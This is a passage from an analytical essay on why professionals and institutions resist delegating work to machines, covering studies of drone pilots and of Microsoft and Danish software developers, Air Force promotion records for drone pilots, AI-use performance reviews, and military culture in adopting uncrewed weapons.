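Battleship sailors faced a similar loss and, on one account, adapted to it. Hallgren (2019), in *Technological Identity and Autonomous Systems*, uses "technological identity" for the sense of self that people find in using a technology. He read wartime articles in the Naval Institute's journal, *Proceedings*, to see how sailors came to terms with the aircraft carrier. Some had earlier dismissed aviation outright, including Admiral William Benson, who said he couldn't conceive of any use the fleet would ever have for aircraft. The wartime writers drew on Alfred Thayer Mahan's theory of sea power, which had justified the battleship, to argue that aircraft extended the fleet's reach and let it do its old work better. A sailor devoted to sea power could therefore welcome aircraft without giving up his identity.

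The evidence for this is rather thin. People who write for a professional journal aren't typical sailors, and one of Hallgren's sources, Lieutenant Commander John Collett, was a naval aviator whose professional identity didn't depend on battleships. Hallgren also says the change of tone followed Pearl Harbor, where aircraft had sunk battleships. The writers may only have found a comfortable way to describe a change that had already happened.

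Clark and Hallgren also give different advice. Clark follows William Bridges, a writer on organisational change, who held that people must give up an old identity completely before they can adopt a new one. She also wants leaders to stress how well uncrewed aircraft fit pilots' existing values, which is hard to reconcile with Bridges. Hallgren would extend the old identity to include the new machine. His example is the MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker. An admiral had promoted it as a way to reduce wear on the Navy's Super Hornet fighters, which have to refuel other aircraft as well as fight. Hallgren would tell the fighter pilots that they'd get more flying hours and never have to fly a tanker mission again. If that would win them over, identity makes people more eager to delegate the parts of a job that they don't see as really theirs.

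### How drone crews make sense of their work

*The Lived Experience of Military Pilots Under Threat of Professional Identity Loss* (Knollmueller, 2018) reports interviews with seven pilots whom the Air Force reassigned from traditional aircraft to drones between 2003 and 2016. They described pride in their achievements, a lack of recognition, and a threat to their identity as pilots. Knollmueller concludes that being a pilot can become less important to someone's identity, and that people's reactions may depend on how long they have been in the profession. The interviews show that some pilots react this way, but seven are too few to estimate how many do, and pilots who chose drones might have described the change differently.

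Elish (2018), in *24/7*, did fourteen months of fieldwork between 2010 and 2015 among Air Force officers, contractors and others involved in drone operations. The officers defended the work as honourable military service, which suggests that they took pride in something other than flying. That position was difficult to hold because the job was coming to resemble civilian employment, with its talk of compensation, flexibility and security.

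Crews also had moral doubts that were separate from concerns about their occupation. In *Drone Pilots*, Rauch and Ansari used personal diaries and other sources to study people in the Air Force's drone operations. The work combined distance from the target with a kind of intimacy, the boundary between work and home broke down, and crews were torn over whether what they did was right. Conscience is therefore another motive to distinguish from professional identity. An officer who won't let a machine choose whom to kill may be protecting a moral belief and care little about the standing of pilots.

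All three studies are about remote control, so software developers are a better group to study for evidence about handing over decisions.

### What Microsoft developers would hand over

For a survey published in July 2026, Choudhuri and colleagues emailed 8,000 Microsoft developers, sampled at random across roles, teams and regions, and received 1,193 responses (14.9 percent). They removed 309 responses that were incomplete, patterned or failed an attention check, and 24 from people with no experience of AI tools. They then dropped 412 people whose written answers had no substance, which left 448. Before that last step, the counts are identical to those of a survey the group ran in July 2025, so the 448 appear to be a subset of the same people. If so, their answers are about seventeen months old, and coding agents have improved a great deal since.

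The developers rated tasks on four scales: how important the task was (value), how far they identified with it (identity), how responsible they felt for the result (accountability) and how much mental effort it took (demand). They also wrote down where they most wanted AI to play a role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three AI models from different companies used fixed rules to place these written answers on the five-level scale, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Two researchers recoded the answers of 67 developers and agreed closely with the models. This process produced 1,535 responses, each recording the most autonomy one developer would accept on one task.

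The median response was level 3, which requires a person's approval. In 74 percent of responses, the developer kept that approval or allowed the machine even less autonomy. Another 10 percent accepted an optional veto and 16 percent accepted full automation, so most of those who gave up approval also gave up the veto. This last result may reflect how the responses were coded. Someone who writes that AI should just handle the tests may not have considered whether to keep a veto, and coders can agree on how to classify that sentence without knowing what the writer would have said if asked.

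The type of work made a large difference to how much autonomy developers would accept. The table gives the odds that a developer would accept a higher level of autonomy on other types of work than on development work. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Type of work | Median level | Odds, compared with development | Often handed over | Often kept |
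|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 3 | 1 | Refactoring, drafting code | Steering and reviewing the code |
| Quality and risk | 3 | 1.67 | Generating tests, security scans | Code review, choosing which tests to run |
| Infrastructure and operations | 3 | 0.79 (not significant) | Setting up build pipelines | Changes to live systems |
| Design and planning | 2 | 0.42 | Organising work items, brainstorming | Final decisions |
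| Meta-work (mentoring, communication, learning, documentation) | 2 | 0.33 | Documentation, first drafts of messages | Mentoring, sensitive talks with clients |

Choudhuri and colleagues then asked which ratings predicted where a developer would stop. The next table shows how the odds of crossing each boundary change when a rating is one standard deviation higher, with 95 percent confidence intervals. A figure below 1 means that a higher rating goes with more reluctance to cross.

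| Rating | Action boundary: the machine may produce the work | Decision boundary: approval becomes optional |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.07) | 0.78 (0.64 to 0.95) |
| Accountability | 0.82 (0.70 to 0.98) | 0.91 (0.76 to 1.09) |
| Demand | 0.97 (0.83 to 1.14) | 1.20 (1.05 to 1.42) |
| Value | 0.95 (0.79 to 1.13) | 1.05 (0.87 to 1.27) |

Feeling accountable for a task and identifying with it appear to affect developers through separate mechanisms. Developers who feel accountable for a task want to produce the work themselves, while those who identify with it will let a machine produce the work but won't give up the final judgment. Heavy demands make developers more willing to hand over control, because approving everything is itself a burden.

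The survey supports the finding that developers are somewhat less willing to give up control over tasks they identify with, but it doesn't establish that this effect differs between the decision and action boundaries. Identity has a significant effect at the decision boundary and not at the action boundary, but the two intervals overlap across most of their range, as do the two for accountability. The true effects could therefore be the same at both boundaries.

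### How much identity explains

The effect is small. In a check that used the whole sample, Choudhuri and colleagues found that identifying one standard deviation more strongly with a task multiplied by 0.85 the odds that a developer would waive approval and let the machine decide. For a developer with a 26 percent chance of waiving approval, the average across all responses, that lowers the chance by about three percentage points, to 23 percent.

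In the same check, the odds for meta-work were 0.32 times those for development. If the developer's 26 percent was for a coding task, the figure for meta-work would be about 10 percent. One standard deviation more risk tolerance would raise the 26 percent to 33 percent. A manager can predict what a developer will delegate better from the type of task or the developer's risk tolerance than from identity.

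In the main model, the four ratings, the developers' experience and attitudes, and the type of work together accounted for 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy (marginal R-squared = 0.07). The share rose to 49% when the model also included each developer's personal tendency to delegate more or less. So developers differ consistently from one another, for reasons the survey mostly did not measure.

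Identity could matter more than these figures suggest. The researchers measured it with a single question per task, and a noisy measure tends to make an effect look smaller. They also controlled for the type of work, so if developers keep mentoring because they identify with it, part of that effect is attributed to the type of work instead. On the other hand, some of the effect may be enjoyment alone, because their definition of identity includes enjoying a task for its own sake. That definition also makes it hard to classify the aviator who dreads night landings but considers them essential.

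The survey also cannot show that identity causes the reluctance, because the researchers collected all the data at one time. Delegation may instead weaken identity, if developers who hand testing to an agent stop thinking of it as part of who they are. Expertise could also produce both the identity and the reluctance, since people who know a task well probably identify with it more and notice more of a machine's mistakes. To establish cause, researchers would have to follow the same developers as their tools change, or give better tools to some of them and compare the groups.

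*AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025), which reports the fuller results of the 2025 survey for all 860 developers, presents a harder problem for the claim that identity decides which tasks people keep. Coding ranked first for identity, with 97 percent of developers identifying with it, followed by system design at 91 percent, mentoring at 70 percent, communication with stakeholders at 35 percent and documentation at 31 percent. If the claim were right, coding should be the last thing developers hand over. Yet they would typically let AI write code for their approval, while they often kept mentoring and sensitive messages to clients away from it entirely. The claim fits design and documentation, but not coding or client communication. Identity may help explain why two developers treat the same task differently, but it poorly predicts which tasks developers as a group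 will keep.

Developers may well identify with the judgment in coding more than the typing, and keep that judgment by approving the code themselves. But this explanation makes it very hard to refute the claim that people keep the work that defines them, because whatever part of a task they keep can then be called the defining part.

The 2025 study also shows that people can keep control of a task and still use AI for it. Across 10,449 ratings, developers were slightly less open to AI support on tasks they identified with (a standardised coefficient of -0.09) but used AI more on them (0.15). They described using it to refine their craft, for instance in learning and research. Developers were also more open to AI support, and used it more, on tasks they were accountable for, although in the later analysis accountability made them less willing to let AI produce the work. This could be because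 people want help checking work they answer for but still want to do it themselves.

### Bounded delegation

*To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) groups written answers from the same 860 developers into 22 AI systems they wanted built. Half of those who wrote substantive answers about development work wanted help with technical debt, the maintenance that old code accumulates. Nearly as many of those who wrote about documentation, communication and other meta-work wanted AI to keep documents in step with the code. Developers attached conditions to all 22 systems, usually that a person approve the result. The researchers call this pattern "bounded delegation", meaning that AI should take over the assembly work around the craft but not the craft itself.

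The researchers divide the boundary into two parts. One reflects the limits of current tools, such as confident wrong answers, and may move as models improve. The other reflects agency, meaning decisions that developers want to keep however good the tools become. For example, developers would let an architecture tool generate alternatives but not choose between them. The researchers say that developers drew this line even for tasks they acknowledged AI could plausibly handle. This is the claim about identity, but the researchers don't report how many developers acknowledged this.

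They also predict that the boundary is unlikely to move just because models get better, but a survey from a single month can't show that. The questionnaire asked developers what they didn't want AI to handle, so it isn't surprising that the systems came with conditions. One developer said that AI should never make the final decision because people should be accountable for it. Someone with no attachment to the craft could hold that view, since it is about responsibility.

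### Engineers who adopted AI and felt the loss

For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (September 2026), Alami, Paja and Tiwari interviewed 21 employees of a large Danish software company who had already begun to delegate work to AI. The interviews took place about a year after the company introduced AI tools. It has 1,200 staff and builds systems for regulated fields such as public health and taxation. All ten software engineers described disruption to what the researchers call their craft identity, as did one of the three architects. None of the three testers or five senior managers did.

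An engineer who had thought of himself as someone who writes code said he now "prompts an AI and then reads the code". An architect who minded the change called himself a "prompt monkey". He had lost the close contact with code that he loved, but he was delighted to have, in effect, his own developer, and he could now build prototypes without asking anyone.

Alami and colleagues suggest that the harm to professional identity depends on how much of a role's central activity the AI takes over. AI produced code for engineers, which is their central activity, whereas it helped testers with their evaluation by finding gaps in their tests. Melegati offers another reason why engineers might suffer more. Developers who check a machine's code are doing something close to testing, which earlier research found software professionals see as tedious work for second-class citizens. If this explanation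 is right, engineers are hurt partly by a loss of status.

The count of ten out of ten is limited evidence. One relevant passage in an interview was enough to count a participant, the participants were volunteers, and 19 of the 21 had at least ten years in the industry, so they had formed their habits long before these tools existed. The sample included only three testers, so confirming the contrast between roles would require a larger study.

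Alami and colleagues found little opposition to AI itself. People who used it less did so mainly because of compliance rules, a lack of suitable uses and the pressure of ordinary work. The engineers responded to the loss in different ways. One began each day by coding by hand to keep his skills, others redefined their job as delivering software rather than writing code, and some put up with it. A threat to identity evidently does not produce resistance by itself, at least where the employer is pressing hard for adoption. The company rated staff on a five-level scale of AI maturity, and a test manager thought that everyone was "motivated to use AI by fear". She had declined to try more advanced AI integrations out of concern for her job, not her craft. A mistake would be riskier for her because "a tester is easier to fire than an architect".

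### Whether "identity" means quality

Developers' reluctance to use AI for tasks they identify with could instead reflect worries about quality. The Microsoft analyses cannot rule this out, because their statistical models do not measure how good each developer thought AI was at each task. If developers identify most with difficult work, and AI is worst at difficult work, then identity will appear to predict reluctance even if only quality matters. Many of the written answers were complaints about quality, including invented facts, code that nobody could maintain, and designs that fell back on old patterns.

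The Danish case gives the sceptic some support. The company first used GitHub Copilot but abandoned it after three months because engineers complained about the quality of the code. It switched to Claude Code, and a senior manager later described a developer who hadn't written a line of code in a month. Better tools seem to have removed at least some of the reluctance. But quality was also part of how these engineers saw themselves. One said that his colleagues were committed to delivering it and were "scared to be pushed to produce poor quality". For someone like that, using an unreliable tool conflicts with both professional identity and good practice, and it may be impossible to say which is the real objection.

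Concerns about quality can't explain every refusal, though. Some Microsoft developers said they wanted to keep coding because they enjoyed it and saw it as the core of their work, and they didn't complain about the AI. The Danish engineers still felt the loss while using tools they described as very powerful. The officers who condemned the Wampanoag did so even though a trial had answered their doubts. Identity therefore seems to be a real cause, but probably only a small share of refusals can be explained by identity alone, without quality, accountability or rank. Researchers could measure that share directly by asking developers which tasks they would still keep if an AI system's work were as good as their own and just as easy to check.

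## Careers, promotion and rank

Career incentives are the effects of a choice on a person's promotion, pay, rank, credit or continued employment. For example, a pilot with no attachment to the cockpit may turn down a drone posting because it would end his chances of becoming a general. Career incentives are easier to study than identity because armed forces record promotions and command assignments.

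### How a promotion system can hold back a machine

Promotion decisions can hold back a new specialty even when nobody dislikes the machine or acts in bad faith. The senior people who decide whether to adopt a new way of working usually made their own careers in the old one. When deciding whom to promote, they look for experience they recognise, such as hours in a fighter. Ambitious juniors notice this and avoid the new specialty, and commanders who must give someone up for it send the people they will miss least. The specialty then builds a weak record, which seems to confirm the senior people's low opinion of it.

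The political scientist Stephen Rosen has the best-known theory of how militaries overcome resistance to new ways of fighting. According to Small Wars Journal's summary (2025), a service changes substantially when its senior officers redefine how it will fight and create a path to promotion for young officers who take up the new way. Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Spinetta's *The Glass Ceiling for Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2013) reports Rosen's view that a new way of fighting usually takes hold no faster than its young practitioners reach senior rank. USNI Blog's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014) describes the pace of institutional change in Rosen's account as generational.

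Spinetta, an F-15 pilot who had also held command in the drone force, found a precedent in the 1950s. Bomber pilots then ran the US Air Force, and General Curtis LeMay, who led them, argued that long-range missiles would become reliable only after long experience in the field. He also put missiles last on his list of things to fund, so they could not get that experience. General Thomas White overruled him. In 1958 White created a separate career field for missile officers, with a badge that had no pilot's wings on it, and when a list of new brigadier generals came to him with too many bomber pilots, he sent it back. By 1964 the Air Force had six missile wings, each with a commander's post that could lead to general. (A wing is a large unit made up of several squadrons.)

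White had spent much of his career as an attaché and had never been a bomber pilot, so he had less to lose than the men he overruled. But Spinetta doesn't examine whether LeMay was right about the reliability of the early missiles, and the Soviet threat gave the service a strong reason to build them regardless of the effect on officers' careers.

### The drone pilots' record

Half a century later the Air Force was running a large drone force with no career path for its pilots, and it borrowed them from other aircraft. In 2008 its chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, admitted that the service's own personnel policies had turned the drone community into a "leper colony". Two years later he created the 18X career field for officers who would fly only drones.

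Early figures on drone pilots' promotion were poor. Spinetta cites a 2012 letter in which Senators Harry Reid and Carl Levin complained that the share of drone officers promoted to major had fallen from 96 to 78 percent in five years, while other career fields stayed between 91 and 96 percent. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 24 promotion boards from 2006 onwards. Drone pilots had a below-average promotion rate on 20 of them and the lowest rate of any career field on nine. Some of these results mean little by themselves because fewer than ten drone pilots were eligible on eight of the boards.

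Spinetta's main concern was how pilots became generals. They had to command a wing first, as every chief of staff in the previous 50 years had done. He counted 26 wing commands for fighter pilots and one for drone pilots, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, although drone pilots had become the second-largest group of aviators. Only fighter pilots had ever held the Creech command. The Creech wing had eight squadrons, while a fighter wing had two or three. The count of 26 is slightly high because it includes test wings and an air base wing in Turkey, but the gap would be nearly as large without them.

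He also cites a 2001 thesis which found that fighter pilots made up 5.3 percent of the force and held 67 percent of its four-star posts. Fighter pilots seem to have captured the senior ranks, though the imbalance partly reflects the larger fighter force that existed when those generals joined decades earlier. There were 79 tactical squadrons in 1964 and 54 in 2013.

### Weak candidates or a biased board

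The Air Force had not sent its best people to drones, so low promotion rates don't prove that drone pilots were treated unfairly. Stars and Stripes reported that in 2009 the service was taking 100 new pilots a year straight from flight school for drones, and that none had volunteered. The colonel who led the Pentagon's drone task force had moved to drones after a back injury ended his time in the F-15. Commanders of crewed squadrons told GAO that most of their peers sent less skilled pilots and less competent officers to drones, and an Air Force document stated the same.

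Selection of this kind can produce the whole gap. Suppose a board promotes 98 percent of strong officers and 70 percent of weak ones, regardless of what they fly. If 85 percent of officers in an ordinary specialty are strong, about 94 percent of them get promoted. If only 30 percent of drone officers are strong, about 78 percent of them do. These inputs are invented, but they reproduce the senators' figures without any bias on the board's part.

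The Air Force's personnel centre already had a statistical model of what helps an officer's promotion, in which attending a military college in person and holding an advanced degree mattered most. The Air Force could have used it to check whether being a drone pilot itself held officers back, once their records were taken into account. GAO found that the centre had never added that factor to the model, so nobody knew. GAO recommended adding it, and five years later this was the only one of its seven recommendations still outstanding.

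Overwork is another reason people avoid drone piloting, and it may matter more to some of them than rank. Drone pilots in all ten of GAO's focus groups said they had little chance to pursue the schooling and other development that promotion boards reward. Major Charles Washuk's *Grounding the RPA Force* (2016), a student paper at an Air Force college, describes shifts of 13 to 14 hours and notes that the service blamed the pace of work for pilots leaving. GAO was still reporting burnout and too few crews in 2020.

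But selection does not fully clear the Air Force of bias. Commanders sent weaker pilots to drones partly because they thought drones mattered less, so even a perfectly fair promotion board would have passed on the effects of that earlier judgment.

The rules for choosing commanders are better evidence of a barrier than the promotion rates, since they exclude people regardless of merit. To compete for wing command in 2012, a pilot needed 50 hours in the relevant type of aircraft within the previous seven years. The screening board had categories for fighters, bombers, transports and radar planes, but none for drones, and hours spent flying drones didn't count, so an officer who had spent a whole career on drones could not apply to lead the drone wing. The Air Force did make an exception for pilots who had flown only training aircraft.

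### What changed after 2010

Drone pilots' promotion rates recovered. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) found that from 2013 to 2017 their rates were mostly similar to those of other pilots for ranks up to lieutenant colonel. The table shows the promotion boards for which the report gives full counts. Mobility pilots fly transports and tankers.

| Promotion to | Drone pilots | Fighter pilots | Bomber pilots | Mobility pilots |
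|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, 2014 | 29 of 31 (94%) | 189 of 201 (94%) | 47 of 50 (94%) | 355 of 388 (91%) |
| Lieutenant colonel, 2017 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 75 of 90 (83%) | 18 of 23 (78%) | 143 of 199 (72%) |
| Colonel, 2016 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 32 of 51 (63%) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 34 of 65 (52%) |

The very low promotion rate to colonel is weak evidence because it is based on only five drone pilots. Even if each had a 60 percent chance of promotion, one or none would be promoted about 9 percent of the time. GAO found a gap at that rank throughout the period, but fewer than ten drone pilots were eligible in any year.

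Air Force officials credited the new career field, which they said had produced stronger candidates. The dates only partly fit this explanation, which would otherwise be good evidence for Rosen. Officers take about ten years to reach major, so a lieutenant who joined the field in 2010 would have been considered for major around 2020. However, the early trial classes included officers with several years' service, and some of them may be among the 31 eligible in 2014. The Air Force had also reserved 46 college places for drone pilots in 2012, and since 2008 it had been telling promotion boards to allow for their unusual careers. Drone pilots fared so badly on the boards of the next few years that these instructions can't have done much by themselves. The most likely explanation seems to be a mix of better candidates and better access to schooling.

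Staff jobs for drone pilots did not keep up with the growth of the drone force. In 2018 the Air Force needed 2,404 drone pilots and 3,951 fighter pilots in all, but it had 83 staff posts that required a drone pilot and 330 that required a fighter pilot. Officers use such posts to gain the broad experience they need for the highest ranks.

### The career field in 2025 and 2026

The first officers to spend their careers on drones have reached the middle ranks. One took command of an attack squadron in the Ohio Air National Guard in October 2019, according to the military news service DVIDS. Creech Air Force Base's *Pipeline MQ-9 Pilots step into leadership* describes another, the first such officer to lead an attack squadron at Creech. *18X hits major milestone*, by Senior Airman Victoria Nuzzi, reports that pilots who had flown only drones first earned the top pilot rating in 2025. The rating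 requires 15 years as a pilot, so the class of 2010 could not have earned it much earlier, and the milestone is better evidence that pilots stayed than that anyone removed an obstacle.

The Air Force now has two drone wings instead of one. It created the second in September 2025, and the wing's commander said the effort had taken about ten years. He had flown the F-15C before moving to drones, according to Senior Airman Kylie Barrow's *25th Attack Wing becomes ACC's newest wing*. The officer who took over the Creech wing in June 2025 had flown F-16s (Creech Air Force Base, *Colonel Trevor T. Merrell*). Former fighter pilots thus led both wings fifteen years after the career field began.

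Age may explain this. Merrell joined in 2003 and took 22 years to reach command of a wing. On the same timetable, someone who became a lieutenant in 2010 would reach it in about 2032. If fighter pilots still hold both posts by then, age will no longer be the explanation.

Current promotion rates for drone pilots aren't public in any useful form. The Air Force Personnel Center's *Air Force releases latest field grade officer promotions* reports that the 2025 board selected 485 of 1,041 candidates in air operations and special warfare for lieutenant colonel, or 47 percent. Another release from the center with the same title reports that 206 of 671 were selected for colonel, or 31 percent. Neither release separates drone pilots from the rest, so any claim about whether the glass ceiling still exists relies on figures that stop in 2017.

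General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress in May 2026 that the Reaper drone had flown far more strikes against Iran than any other aircraft and called it the "most valuable player", according to Defense Daily's *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes*. But the Air Force has lost at least 45 Reapers in the region, and the fleet is down to about 135, below the required minimum of 189. Military Times' *US Air Force speeds Reaper successor timeline after Iran losses* (2026) reports plans for at least 180 cheaper replacements, which should keep drone crews in work.

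All this counts against a strict reading of Rosen. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted drones and the Secretary of Defense insisted on them, so they spread through the Air Force even though flying them was bad for a career. A promotion path was not needed to get drones into use, but it may matter more for whether a service keeps investing in them once the outside pressure eases. Spinetta notes that in 2012 and 2013 the Air Force halved its planned Reaper purchases, cancelled the Reaper's planned successor and moved to retire some of its Global Hawks. He blames fighter pilots protecting the F-35. Budgets were also shrinking, so a service run by drone pilots might have cut some of the same programmes.

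Newer uncrewed jets may not need a new career path. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed one in flight, acting as an airborne "quarterback" (Cristina Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). A machine that adds to a fighter pilot's command doesn't threaten his promotion, so it could be easier to accept than the Predator was. The drone community also has some claim to these jets. O'Shea, in *432nd Wing celebrates leadership legacy, welcomes new commander*, says that a team experimenting with them was due to move to Creech. Which group gets the command posts will show whose careers benefit from the new aircraft.

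### A medal that lasted two months

In February 2013 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta announced the Distinguished Warfare Medal, which was to rank above the Bronze Star, for drone and cyber operators whose work had an extraordinary effect on a battle they weren't physically in. Veterans' groups and members of Congress objected that it would outrank awards that troops earn under fire. In April Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, cancelled the medal before anyone had received it and replaced it with a small device to pin on existing medals.

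Many of those who objected to the medal for drone crews were veterans with no promotion left to protect. They complained mostly about where it ranked, because they thought danger should count for more than effect. People often cite their objections as proof that the military looks down on drone crews, but the dispute was about honour, and reforming the promotion system would not resolve it.

### Reviews that reward using AI

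Technology companies have given their staff the opposite incentive. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online-shopping company Shopify, told employees in April 2025 that using AI was now a baseline expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Teams that wanted to hire first had to show why AI couldn't do the work. Two months later Business Insider reported that Julia Liuson, who ran Microsoft's developer division, had told managers to consider AI use when judging performance and had called it "no longer optional". Meta told staff that from 2026 it would assess them on what they achieved with AI. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who had no good reason for failing to try the company's AI coding tools within about a week.

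Senior executives at these companies gain from AI adoption much as fighter generals gained from fighters. Microsoft and Meta build AI, and a chief executive who has told investors that AI will make staff more productive needs staff to use it. The loop can therefore run in reverse, as executives' enthusiasm for AI raises usage and the high usage figures then seem to justify the enthusiasm.

The Microsoft survey of what developers would delegate is also harder to interpret, because the answers appear to date from July 2025, a few weeks after the news of Liuson's message. Some developers may have accepted more autonomy in their answers than they would have otherwise.

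Whether such pressure produces useful delegation depends a lot on what the employer measures. In the earlier example, a developer needs 60 minutes to write a change by hand and 62 on average with an agent, because checking the agent's work takes 50. A review that rewards output favours working by hand, while one that counts AI use favours the agent, even though each change takes two minutes longer. Worse, the developer can look best on both measures by skipping the check. Each change then takes almost no time, but one in five goes out with an error that a colleague may find months later.

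There is some evidence of work being passed on in this way. In *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (2025), Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues surveyed 1,150 American desk workers, 40 percent of whom said that in the past month they had received AI-made material that looked finished but left them to do the real work. The survey relies on people's impressions and doesn't compare companies that reward AI use with companies that don't, so it can't show that incentives caused the problem. The Danish software company that graded staff on AI maturity is a more direct but ambiguous case, since its staff described both fear and real gains. A proper test would introduce the review criterion in some teams before others and then measure faults as well as usage.

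### Who gets the credit

The person who asks an AI to do work usually gets both the credit and the blame for it. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many journals follow, said that chatbots should not be listed as authors because they can't take responsibility for the accuracy of what they write. Norms in software development have been looser. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code listed Claude as a co-author of each change it saved, alongside the developer, unless the developer turned this off.

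Engineers may have a reason to hide their use of AI from colleagues. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), by Oguz Acar and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 1,026 engineers reviewed the same piece of code. Those who were told that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 percent lower on average. A developer at a company that rewards AI use may therefore want the boss, but not close colleagues, to know about the agent. If both motives affect what developers report, an employer's figures on AI use will be too high in some places and too low in others. However, the engineers in the experiment were judging a stranger, and the penalty may well have shrunk as coding agents have become common.

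### When careers slow a handover, and when they rush it

Timing matters as much as the size of a reward. Command of a squadron, group or wing lasts about two years on the Air Force's model career path, but automatic landing for the Reaper was not ready until twelve years after the Pentagon's complaint. An officer who championed it would have had to defend the cost and the early failures, and a successor several postings later would have taken the credit. Leaving things as they are is therefore safer for an officer's career, even if the officer thinks the machine is better.

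Developers are often in the opposite position. The agent's output appears the same day and counts in the next performance review, while a hidden fault may surface after the developer has changed teams. Career incentives then favour handing decisions to the agent early, because requiring approval takes time and preventing faults doesn't earn a promotion. A military commander with two years to show results could likewise field an autonomous system quickly and leave before it fails.

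An employer can change this without first deciding how much to delegate. It could hold people accountable for faults in work they approved, even after they move on, and give as much credit for a justified refusal as for a successful handover. White did something similar for missile officers when he returned the promotion list, but he could see the bias in the names. A chart of rising AI use doesn't show errors, so a manager would have to count them separately.

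## Organisational culture and which machines get adopted

A military service may keep buying the same kinds of machine even after a new chief of staff rewrites the promotion rules. One reason may be organisational culture, the beliefs an organisation takes for granted about what its work is and who should do it. *軍事創新與軍隊文化* (Military Innovation and Military Culture), an essay from Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense, summarises the psychologist Edgar Schein's definition of culture as "a theory of what works". Once a method has solved a problem, people teach it to newcomers as the right way to do things and eventually forget that it was a choice.

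Professional identity leaves an organisation when its staff retire, and incentives last only as long as the rules that set them. Culture can outlast both because it is also passed on through manuals, training courses, budget categories and the stories instructors tell. A rough test for culture is whether an organisation would still choose the same machines if it replaced all its staff, and paid and promoted the newcomers the same whatever they chose, but kept its manuals, training and traditions. If it would, neither the old staff's identity nor their incentives can explain the choice.

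A practice that exists for good reasons would also pass this test, since a navy with new sailors and new pay scales would still carry lifeboats. Nobody can run the test in full, and the nearest real cases are a change of commander, slow turnover at the top, or two organisations that do similar work. For example, fighter pilots had replaced bomber pilots at the top of the US Air Force by the early 1980s, and the service still preferred aircraft with crews. But both groups were pilots, so this case can't show whether the preference came from the service's culture or from the identity of the people running it.

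### Why the United States bought the machines it did

*The Hand Behind Unmanned* (Schneider and Macdonald, 2025) gives the fullest account of how such beliefs affect what a military buys. The idea for the book came from their research on the controllers who direct air strikes. A group of Marines were describing their worries about drones near friendly troops, and one said that they might not like it, but unmanned was inevitable. Schneider and Macdonald disagreed, because people had chosen to buy those aircraft and could have chosen others.

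They reject two simpler explanations, better technology and more money. Better technology alone does not easily explain why the United States bought so many remotely piloted aircraft instead of conventional long-range missiles, why its naval mines changed so little, or why a service run by pilots led adoption. If money were enough, richer militaries would have more uncrewed weapons of every kind. But somebody has to decide how to spend it, and that decision depends on which wars they expect to fight.

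Schneider and Macdonald therefore ask which machines the country adopted. A total would hide the pattern, because a service can buy many uncrewed weapons and still avoid the ones that threaten its favourite work. They also count mines, torpedoes, missiles and satellites as unmanned, so their history doesn't measure how much the military delegated to machines. On the podcast, the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes an anti-ship missile that the Navy had in the 1980s. A ship fired it over the horizon in the general direction of Soviet vessels, and it searched a wide area for a target. It had more freedom to choose its target than a remotely piloted Predator, so a military could buy many such drones and delegate less than it used to.

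Their explanation starts with two beliefs. The first is that new technology periodically revolutionises war. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for four decades, promoted a version in which long-range sensors would guide precise weapons. Carl Rhodes, in the Australian Army's *Land Power Library*, describes how Marshall's office translated Soviet research on automation in the 1980s and Marshall cultivated junior officers who later reached senior posts.

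The other belief, which took hold after Vietnam, is that the American public won't tolerate casualties. At the book's launch at the Hoover Institution, Schneider said the evidence for it is mixed, since Americans seem to mind casualties most when they expect to lose a war or don't believe in it. But officers learned it as fact, and it made uncrewed aircraft attractive to them.

Each service then filters these ideas through its view of itself. The Air Force has adopted more uncrewed systems than the other services, Schneider said, but in ways that support its core idea of strategic air power. In the 1920s and 1930s, the Navy neglected torpedoes and mines, ranking them below the aircraft, submarines and carriers it wanted. It entered the Second World War with torpedoes hardly more reliable than those of the First.

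Adoption also depends on advocates inside the system, who promote a particular weapon for years, often without success, until a war or a political crisis frees up money. The attacks of September 2001 freed up money for drones. Schneider and Macdonald think this later hurt the United States, because the money went to aircraft suited to hunting insurgents and not to the missiles and mines it would need against a major power.

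Reviewers of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* admire its research more than its theory. In Air University's review, Wes Hutto finds the causes hard to identify. He says the book credits determined individuals, but they succeed only when a war happens to suit their weapon, so events often seem to decide the outcome. He also reports the book's explanation that the Air Force, a pilots' service, took on drones because it felt insecure as an independent service, and so it took the new missions before anyone else could.

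That explanation makes the theory harder to test. If insecurity explains why a service adopts a machine and identity explains why it rejects one, the theory fits either outcome. Schneider's remark about strategic air power is a firmer prediction, but the Predator fits it poorly because it was used mostly to watch and strike small groups of fighters on the ground. Hutto answers that the Air Force accepted such missions only up to a point and favoured aircraft that could also do the service's traditional work.

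Rhodes thinks the book gives too little weight to demand. Commanders needed the Predator, though it was not very advanced, because it could watch a place for longer than crewed aircraft could. He suspects that culture and procurement rules have more influence in peacetime, when nobody urgently needs the machine. Schneider said much the same at the launch, so they may disagree mostly about emphasis. Rhodes still accepts the book's finding that service culture was a greater barrier to uncrewed systems than arguments about capability.

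### Two accounts of the Predator

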